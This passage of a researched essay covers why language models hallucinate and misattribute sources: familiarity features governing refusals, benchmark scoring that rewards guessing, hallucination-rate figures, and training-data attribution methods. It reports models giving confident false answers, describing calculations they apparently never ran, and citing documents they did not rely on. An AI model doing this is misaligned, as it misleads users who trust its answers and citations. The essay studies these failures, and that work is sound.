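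It is less clear that the model lacked the fact. The researchers say it did not know the answer, but they do not report whether it could name one of Karpathy's papers when asked in another way, or complete a reference to one. It may have stored several titles and failed to recall them. In either case, the interventions show why the model did not decline to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes such errors to cases where the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. That does not fit this example well, because the model guessed a paper from Karpathy's field and so had evidently learned what his field was. Such errors may be most likely when a model has learned a fair amount about a person but not the particular fact in the question. Researchers could test this by asking a model for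 papers by hundreds of people at different levels of fame and comparing the rates of false titles and refusals.

One case cannot show how often this mechanism causes errors. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. They offer these examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts.

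### The same signal in other models

The idea of a familiarity signal came from slightly earlier work. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each model to complete facts about them. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the other names.

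They then looked for features that respond to one group and not the other. If a feature is active on a share $f_{\text{known}}$ of the known names and a share $f_{\text{unknown}}$ of the unknown ones, its score is

$$s=f_{\text{known}}-f_{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that detected known names perfectly would score 1, and one that detected unknown names perfectly would score −1. The best features worked across all four kinds of name and were in the model's middle layers. One responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

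The researchers tested whether these features affect refusals by asking the assistant version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every time. Removing that feature greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly. In one example, the model first declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but invented details about him after one of these changes. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

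The researchers found these features with tools trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the assistant. This suggests that pretraining produces the familiarity signal, because the signal helps predict text, and that post-training connects it to phrases such as "I don't have access to that information". Haiku's behaviour fits this account, since only the assistant declined the question about Batkin.

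Strengthening the "unknown" feature also interfered with recall. To answer a question about a singer, a model has to carry information from the singer's name to the place where the answer begins. The components that do this drew less on the name when the feature was strengthened, even if the name was known to the model. A false signal of unfamiliarity might therefore stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored, although the study did not check whether this happens without researchers' intervention.

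The signal has limits. The labels are rough, because a model can guess two facts correctly about a name it has hardly encountered. The changes made to the hidden state were also large, about twice its size. And a model can be familiar with a name without having the right answer. In a separate search for features that predict errors in answers the assistant chose to give, the best feature was more active before a wrong answer than before a right one in about 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. That feature is useful for predicting errors, but it would miss many of them.

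Later work on Haiku confirmed the main finding in a commercial model, and the study of 9,108 papers found that hidden states also contain information about how well known a paper is. But a question that gives a paper's title and asks who wrote it may be harder to handle this way than one about a basketball player, because the title of an obscure paper often consists entirely of familiar words. Nobody has shown how reliably such a title activates the features for unfamiliar things.

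### Fine-tuning on new facts

If post-training teaches a model to abstain on unfamiliar subjects, it could also teach the model to answer anyway. To examine this, Zorik Gekhman and other researchers fine-tuned a model on closed-book questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were new to it (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). The model learned the new facts more slowly than facts that agreed with what it had already stored, and as it learned the new ones, it made more mistakes on other questions. Kalai and colleagues describe the overall pattern as hallucinations first falling, then rising.

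A likely explanation is that fine-tuning on new facts also teaches the model to answer when it does not know. Each new fact pairs an unfamiliar name with a definite answer, so training rewards the model for giving a definite answer when it has nothing stored to support it. The familiarity mechanism, which researchers described later, suggests that the training does this by weakening the connection between unfamiliar names and refusals, but the 2024 experiment did not test that.

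The finding dates from a time when developers were still working out how to teach models to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google reported better factuality in Gemma 2 after adding examples of refusals to its fine-tuning data, and that Meta documented a similar procedure for Llama 3.1. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat fine-tuning as a simple way to add facts, but it does not explain the error rates of assistants whose post-training includes many examples of declining to answer.

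### Why guessing pays in most tests

Many assistants still guess even though developers know how to make a model decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way most tests score answers.

Tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses will score higher on every such test than an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and a developer who wants a high ranking will prefer the one that guesses.

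The researchers checked ten widely used tests, covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the tests use a language model as the grader, and it may mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing.

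Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. A model will sometimes find nothing useful, and the scoring still rewards a guess when that happens.

### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues note that some exams for people, such as Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers. They propose scoring language models the same way and telling them how confident they need to be to answer.

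The size of the penalty follows from the chosen level of confidence. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

$$p-(1-p)k$$

This is above zero only if $p>k/(1+k)$. To make a model answer only when its probability of being right is above a threshold $t$, the test needs a penalty for which $t=k/(1+k)$. Solving for $k$ gives

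$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The next table applies this to "Baker", which had a probability of 0.40 in the earlier invented example, and to a second answer with a probability of 0.80.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 0.40 | Expected score at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 |

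(The September 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always name Baker. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, it should abstain, even though Baker is the most probable name and the correct one. Penalties that reduce false answers therefore also suppress some true ones.

Earlier tests also penalized wrong answers, but the researchers claim two new elements. The first is to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. Otherwise, a heavy penalty favors models that abstain often and a light one favors models that guess, so the ranking depends on a choice the models could not take into account. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. The second is to add penalties to the tests that already dominate the rankings,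 because developers can easily ignore a separate test for hallucinations.

The ranking of the two models in the SimpleQA comparison depends on the scoring rule. By the usual measure, correct answers per hundred questions, o4-mini leads gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 to 22. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that always said "I don't know" would score 0 and beat both. The penalized comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told either model about a penalty.

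### Objections to the grading argument

The argument proves what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but not that tests made today's models guess. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the paper that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They can do so only through developers, who choose the rewards and examples used in post-training with the rankings in mind. This is plausible, especially given the competition between companies, but the 2025 paper supports it with reasoning and a survey of tests, not with an experiment. A convincing experiment would give copies of one base model two courses of post-training that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers, then compare how often the two resulting models guess.

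Penalties also work only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. In the Karpathy case, the signal that should have led to a refusal was wrong. A model with the same fault would still name the ImageNet paper under a heavy penalty, because its internal state would resemble that of a model that had an answer. Post-training with penalties might improve the signal as well as the response to it, but this does not follow from the argument about scoring.

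Another difficulty is that people use assistants for different purposes. Someone trying to trace a half-remembered paper might welcome a name with a 40% chance of being right, while someone preparing a reference list would not. An assistant that declined half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, might also lose users to a competitor that answers more often. Kalai and colleagues accept that the best penalty for an error would depend on the harm it does, but call setting penalties this way impractical for a general test. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A response can also express doubt, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. For the person tracing a paper, "possibly Baker" would be better than a flat "Baker" or a refusal, but their scheme does not reward the added doubt.

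### What test makers changed

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has since adopted part of the proposal. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no deduction for abstaining. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, or a confidence threshold of 0.5.

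The company also added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its general ranking and dropped three older tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. One of the three was MMLU-Pro, which is among the nine tests that gave no credit for "I don't know". Version 5.0.1 uses AA-Omniscience and eight other tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that guesses badly now loses points in a ranking that developers quote, although the other eight tests can easily outweigh the loss.

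### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

Scores on this test have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The highest score on the original version is now 44, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The difference between those figures implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it abstained or gave only part of the answer on the remaining 9%.

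The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

By this measure, Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, although only about one in eight of its answers was wrong. The rate measures what the model does when it does not know the answer, so it is a poor guide to how often users will encounter errors.

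Under this definition, accuracy and the hallucination rate can rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate on the original test than its predecessor, Fable 5. The last three rows of the table follow from the first two.

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
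| Wrong, per 1,000 questions | 220 | 238 |
| Abstained or partly right, per 1,000 | 126 | 90 |
| Right minus wrong, per 1,000 | 434 | 434 |

For every 1,000 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones than Fable 5, as if it had tried 36 more questions and got half of them right. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the extra right and wrong answers cancel out, so the net score stayed the same. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would score −6 per 1,000 questions and Fable 5.1 would score −42.

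Part of the rise in the hallucination rate comes from how the rate is calculated. If Fable 5.1 had given the same 220 wrong answers as Fable 5, its rate would still have risen to 67%, because there were fewer unanswered questions in the denominator. A model that learns new facts can therefore appear to hallucinate more even if it gives no more false answers.

This pattern is common but not universal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that another leading model's hallucination rate rose to 50%, and attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it is uncertain. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates on the revised test, at 4%. They hardly ever give a wrong answer when they cannot give the right one, which shows that a developer can now train a model to abstain consistently.

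A low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot, though, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B comes just behind the Gemini models with 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. Judging by their names, these two models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues point out that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned some must judge each question separately.

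These figures don't measure misattribution directly, since the questions cover professional subjects in general. An obscure paper's authors are probably harder to recall than most facts in the test, so how often a model abstains will matter even more for questions about who wrote such a paper.

### Are models indifferent to the truth?

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than scoring. *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to ChatGPT. In that account, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern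 for truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program is built to produce convincing text. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to report something and has misperceived it.

Pretraining supports them, because the loss rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. "Pickleball" is a good example of the result.

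The claim fits assistants less well, since the SimpleQA figures suggest that they abstain more often on questions they would get wrong. o4-mini answered nearly every question and was right about 24% of the time. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 48% of the questions. If it had known as much as o4-mini and chosen which questions to answer at random, it would have got about 12% of the full set right, but it got 22%. The comparison is rough because the two models may differ in what they have learned, but the gap is large. Changing the features in Gemma and Haiku changes whether the model answers, which suggests how such selection could work.

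Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model can have such a signal without caring about the truth, since it may abstain only because post-training rewarded it for abstaining in certain internal states. That is a fair point about motives, if a model has any. But a model could be indifferent to the truth in this sense and still never say anything false, so indifference explains little about why some answers are wrong.

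The signals also reflect only whether a name is familiar, which is narrower than whether a statement is true. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes familiar names may lack other kinds of self-knowledge. When they asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a certain film or player, it favored "yes" even for names it had no information about.

Frankfurt's term describes particular answers more accurately than whole models, and Anthropic uses it this way. When its researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, they could trace the intermediate calculation inside the model. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation and gave a result, but they found no evidence that it had done one. The Karpathy answer lies between the two. Haiku had a signal that affected whether it answered, but the signal depended on how familiar the name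 was, not on whether Karpathy had written the paper.

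## Three senses in which a text is the source of an answer

When a model names the wrong author, a reader may ask which document the name came from. The reader could mean a document that states the answer, the document that most influenced the model to give it, or the document the model cites. These are usually the same text in careful scholarship, but for a language model they often differ, and sometimes no such document exists.

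In an invented example, Baker, Novak and Hill wrote a paper about a new heart valve. A user asks a model without web search who wrote it, and the model answers "Martin", citing a 2015 review article.

| What the reader looks for | What there is |
|---|---|
| A document that states the answer | None. The training text includes the paper's title page, but that names Baker, Novak and Hill. |
| The document that did most to make "Martin" probable | A conference programme that lists eleven talks by Martin on heart valves and never mentions the paper |
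| The document that the model cites | A real review article, which credits the paper to Baker |

In another version of this example, a forum post in the training text credits the paper to Martin. That post could be the document that states the answer, the one that influenced it and the one the model cites. In a different version, the answer reflects thousands of pages about heart surgery, each of which had little influence, and the 2015 review does not exist. The answer then has no source in any of the three senses.

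### Searching the training text for the answer

If a developer has published a model's training text, anyone can search it for a document that states the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool looks for passages in an answer that also appear word for word in the training text.

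The difficulty is speed. In a test of the tool, the average answer had 458 tokens, which makes about 105,000 possible passages, and comparing each one with the whole training text would take far too long. Liu and colleagues therefore built an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the tokens that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts words by their letters. To look up a passage, the tool finds where it would fall in this order. One of the two neighbouring entries always shares the longest possible beginning with it, so a single lookup is enough for each starting point. The rest is filtering:

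1. The tool finds the longest match from each token of the answer onwards, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match, which favours long passages with unusual words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match.
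4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words.

The search and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found documents with the same words. The user could then open one of them, find the address of the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. A match may cover only a fragment of the answer: "a trial of a new heart valve" might match hundreds of documents and "by Martin and colleagues" hundreds of others, although no document connects the two. A document can also repeat a claim to correct it, as *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* does with the remark about insanity. When GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the first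 one listed averaged 1.82.

Matches also tend to fall outside the most important part of the response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by an OLMo model. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference.

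A failed search also doesn't show that the training text lacks the fact. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and the tool ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did on passages of more than 15 tokens. References have the same problem, because "Baker J, Novak P, Hill S" and "J. Baker, P. Novak and S. Hill" name the same people but share no long run of tokens.

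### Estimating a document's influence

A search for matching words cannot show which documents changed the model's answer. The most direct test of influence is to train the model again without a document and see what happens. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the original model and $\theta_{-z}$ those of a model trained without document $z$. Let $L(q,\theta)$ be the loss on an answer $q$, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The document's influence on the answer is then

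$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta)$$

Suppose "Martin" has a probability of 0.25 in the original model and 0.20 in a model trained without the conference programme. The loss rises from 1.39 to 1.61, so the programme's influence is 0.22. A negative influence would mean the programme had made the answer less probable.

This test needs a separate training run for every document, which is infeasible for billions of them. Influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from the original model alone. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three-step derivation.

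1. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $n$ documents. Now add the loss on document $z$ once more, multiplied by a small number $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ nothing changes, a positive $\epsilon$ gives the document more weight, and $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes it.
2. Work out how far the best parameters move when $\epsilon$ changes slightly. This depends on the document's gradient, $\nabla L(z)$, which measures how strongly the loss on that document responds to each parameter. It also depends on a table called the Hessian, $H$, which measures how sharply the average loss rises when the parameters move. The Hessian acts as resistance from the rest of the training text.
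3. Work out how much that movement changes the loss on the answer, using the answer's own gradient, $\nabla L(q)$.

The result is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Dividing the influence by $n$ gives the estimated rise in the loss on the answer if the document were absent. A document has a large influence if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more probable, especially if moving in that direction barely raises the loss on the other documents.

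For example, suppose a model has only two parameters. The answer's gradient is (0.6, 0.2), the document's gradient is (0.5, 1.0), and the resistance is 2 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. The influence is then 0.6 × 0.5 / 2 + 0.2 × 1.0 / 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. Most of it comes from the second parameter because the document can move that parameter more easily, even though the answer is less sensitive to it. With 1,000 training documents, removing this one would raise the loss by about 0.00055.

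For a real model, researchers have to simplify the calculation in several ways:

- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and the standard corrections for this change what the formula estimates.
- The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that makes 64 quintillion numbers, so researchers replace it with a much simpler table or leave it out.
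- Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so researchers compress it, for example to 65,536 numbers.
- Long documents tend to have large gradients. Many methods therefore scale all gradients to the same length, which turns the result into a score for ranking documents and no longer an estimate of the change in loss.

Retraining is not a perfect standard either, because the outcome also depends on random factors, such as the order in which the model processes the documents. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that averaged out this randomness, using 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure the effect of removing 50 text sequences one at a time.

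Removing one document at a time also misses the combined effect of many documents. If 200 pages link Martin with heart valves, removing any one changes almost nothing, even if the 200 together cause the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such repetition and similar but irrelevant texts both make it harder for attribution methods to find the right documents.

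### What the most influential documents contain

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that the documents that most influence a factual answer are often not the ones that state the fact. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, they ranked all the passages with TrackStar, their own method for estimating influence, and with ordinary search methods. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each of the top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

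| Method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by similarity of meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages that TrackStar found had more effect on the model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top-ranked passage was about a different man, a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have used the first name to guess the country. In another example, about a Dutch man's native language, the top-ranked passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam.

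Part of the difference comes from the test itself. TrackStar picks passages whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, so a training step on such a passage makes the answer more probable. The test also starts from a finished model. If the model learned a common fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may change it little, and the passage would then get a low score. Some results were plainly noise, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

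The results for wrong answers are more relevant to misattribution. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and Chang and colleagues looked for the ten passages that had most influenced each wrong answer. For 28.5% of these answers, at least one of the ten passages stated what the model had said. Many of these answers were actually right, because the question had more than one correct answer. For example, the answer key gives Ricky Gervais's occupation as comedian, and the model said "actor". Only 7.1% of all the influential passages stated the model's answer. A much larger share matched the question or the answer only in part, for instance by mentioning one of the two names. This fits the account of wrong answers as guesses from associations, and it suggests that most of them don't come from a single document that makes the same mistake.

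The kind of question also affects which documents influence the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked a sample of 5 million training documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems per model. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer.

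| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical problems with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The influential documents for the mathematical problems tended to show a method. Documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or formulas, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced the others too, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

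Who wrote a paper is a factual question, so its answer should depend on a few particular documents and not on a general method. The percentages do not carry over, however, because Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small part of the training text, and chance determined whether it included the documents that mattered most for a given fact. They also attribute the larger model's lower figure to the more obscure questions it was asked, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

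### Testing influence by retraining

Neither study retrained its large models without the influential documents. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with smaller models, about the size of GPT-2. They tested only facts that link two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, where at least ten training sentences mentioned both. For each fact that a model had learned, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both things. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that one was very common. Then they trained a new model on what was left.

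| Training text | Facts tested | Right with the full text | Right after the deletions | Facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 |
| Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text | 601 | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 |

The first model had learned about 660 of the Wikipedia facts, and the new model lost 261 of them, or about 40%. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, a small drop that the researchers emphasise, because the new model got about 160 other facts right. Some of these gains arose because each question had a fixed list of possible answers. For example, deleting the sentences about Warsaw removed a competing answer, so the new model correctly chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance probably accounts for some of the gains and losses, since the researchers trained each model only once.

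However, about 60% of the learned facts survived without the sentences that stated them. The researchers may have missed some of these sentences, for instance ones that used an unusual form of a name. A model can also use general patterns to pick the right answer from a list of about 30. A separate retraining study by Nadkarni and others, which Sindlinger and colleagues cite, also found that sentences mentioning both things in a fact do not fully explain how models learn it.

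Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences for the facts that had disappeared. To isolate each fact, they measured how much a sentence favoured the true statement over a false version of it. In the heart-valve example, this would separate documents that favour Martin over Baker from those that make any surgeon's name more probable. Among the ten most influential sentences from Wikipedia, 19% mentioned both things in the fact and 66% mentioned only one. The same methods did much better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top sentences for one pattern were examples of it.

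This supports Chang and colleagues' finding that influential texts often do not state the fact. It does not show that the sentences with only one name were irrelevant, because the deletions included many such sentences. The models were also small. Chang and colleagues found that the most influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch may be less severe in today's largest models.

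*DataDignity* (2026) avoids some of the uncertainty by using invented encyclopedia articles. It trains models further on the articles, asks questions about them and tests whether a method can find the article that states the fact in each response. That article may not be the document that most influenced the response's wording.

### Citations that come from the parameters

When a model without search writes "according to a 2015 review", it generates that citation the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the citation can be wrong for all the same reasons. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that the quality of the references models recall rises along an S-shaped curve as models get larger and topics become more common in the training text. At the bottom of the curve, models fill a standard template with invented details.

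The citation is not an independent check either, because the model writes it after "Martin", which makes a reference that fits Martin more probable than one that contradicts him. A reader who takes the matching citation as confirmation may be treating one error as two pieces of evidence.

A model can also answer questions about a document's content correctly without being able to name the document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers. Its answers scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper.

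### Training models to name their sources

Developers could try to teach models where each fact came from. In 2024 Khalifa and others proposed source-aware training, which attaches an identifier to each document during training and then teaches the model to give the identifier with its answers. It worked on invented biographies, in which each sentence stated one simple fact.

Huang and colleagues tried it on real Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with invented documents that no model could have processed before. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 in two ways. In passive indexing, they only added the title at the end of each passage. Active indexing also used many artificial exercises, which contained seven times as many tokens as the documents. Some exercises gave the model a title and asked about the document's contents. Others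 required it to combine facts from several documents and cite the right title for each.

| Source of the questions | GPT-4.1, no extra training | Passive indexing | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 23.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 0.0% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.0% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | not tested | 2.4% | 24.4% |

The percentages are the shares of citations that were correct. Wikipedia was the easiest source to cite without special training because its titles are often the name of the subject. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1 because the trained models could choose only from a list of real titles, while GPT-4.1 could write anything.

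Models trained with passive indexing failed in much the same way as the models that could recite a biography but not answer questions about it. With more repetition, a passively trained model's accuracy at naming the right title rose from 27.0% to 74.6% when it was given the document's full text, but fell from 7.8% to 6.0% when it was given only the question and its own answer. With active indexing, accuracy was 95.2% from the full text and 54.2% from the question and answer.

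The actively trained model had learned real links between facts and titles, and wasn't just guessing titles that sounded like the answer. The researchers tested this by sorting the questions about invented documents by how many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one did. In the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average for resemblance, 40% of the citations were still correct, compared with 56% in the easiest group.

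Such links still do not show how the model learned a fact. Qwen2.5's earlier training text probably already contained many of the Wikipedia facts. The exercises taught it to cite the title of a document that states the fact, but that document may have had little to do with why the model could answer. Even with active indexing, about two-thirds of the citations were wrong. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, reports that 72% of the approaches that rely on a model's parameters for attribution only test existing models, without changing their design or training text.

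### What access to the source repairs

Most assistants now search for documents when a user asks a question. The software adds the documents it finds to the prompt, and the model writes an answer with links to them. If the search finds the title page of the heart-valve paper, the model no longer has to recall Baker's name, because the name is in the prompt. This solves much of the problem. Models that often confused two similar scientists made almost no errors once they had both profiles. The reader can also open the link and check the name.

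Search can also prevent invented references. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a passage refers to by searching a database of scholarly work. The model returns an entry from the database instead of writing a reference itself, so it can choose the wrong paper but can't invent one.

One remaining kind of error occurs when the supplied documents conflict with what the model has learned. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested this with false statements, such as a text that gives London as the capital of Poland. Across 31 models, a model was more likely to keep to its learned answer if it was larger or if the subject was common in training text, although model families differed considerably. This tendency helps when the supplied text is false, but it causes errors when a document corrects a popular misattribution, because the misattribution is what the model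 has learned best. For an obscure paper, the model has learned less that could conflict with the title page, so it should follow the page more readily.

The model may also answer correctly but cite the wrong place. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDF documents averaging 41 pages. The models had to mark the part of the page, such as a paragraph or table, that supported each answer.

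| Model | Answer score | Answer and citation both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

The first three models have almost the same answer scores, but their citations differ greatly in quality. Poorly drawn boxes accounted for only 1–5% of each model's failures, while citations of the wrong page or the wrong part of a page accounted for 35–52%. The gap between the two columns is only a rough guide to how often a right answer had a wrong citation, because the answer score gives partial credit and the joint score does not. Newer models have also appeared since the test. Despite these limits, the test shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the citation next to it is correct.

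A correct citation may not show how the model arrived at its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. If a user asks for the capital of Germany and the search finds a page that names Berlin, the model may give the answer it learned in training and then cite the page because it agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were not faithful, though the usual rate may be lower. Some systems produce such citations by design, because the model writes the answer first and the software looks for supporting documents afterwards.

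This may not matter to someone who only wants to check a name, since the page still shows who wrote the paper. It matters more to someone who trusts an answer because it seems to come from a reliable page. A model that answers correctly without using the page may also fail to use it when its own answer is wrong.

### Sourcing errors in news answers

The largest test of citations in everyday use covered news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Major accuracy problems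 appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing.

The 31% includes answers that gave no source, so it is not a rate of false attribution. A BBC/EBU guide to the study's findings lists several kinds of sourcing error, including invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and wrong credit for syndicated articles, which one outlet produces and others republish. An assistant would make this last mistake if it credited the Miami Herald with the New York Times's report on Rosenbaum's book, even though the link would work and the article would support the claim.

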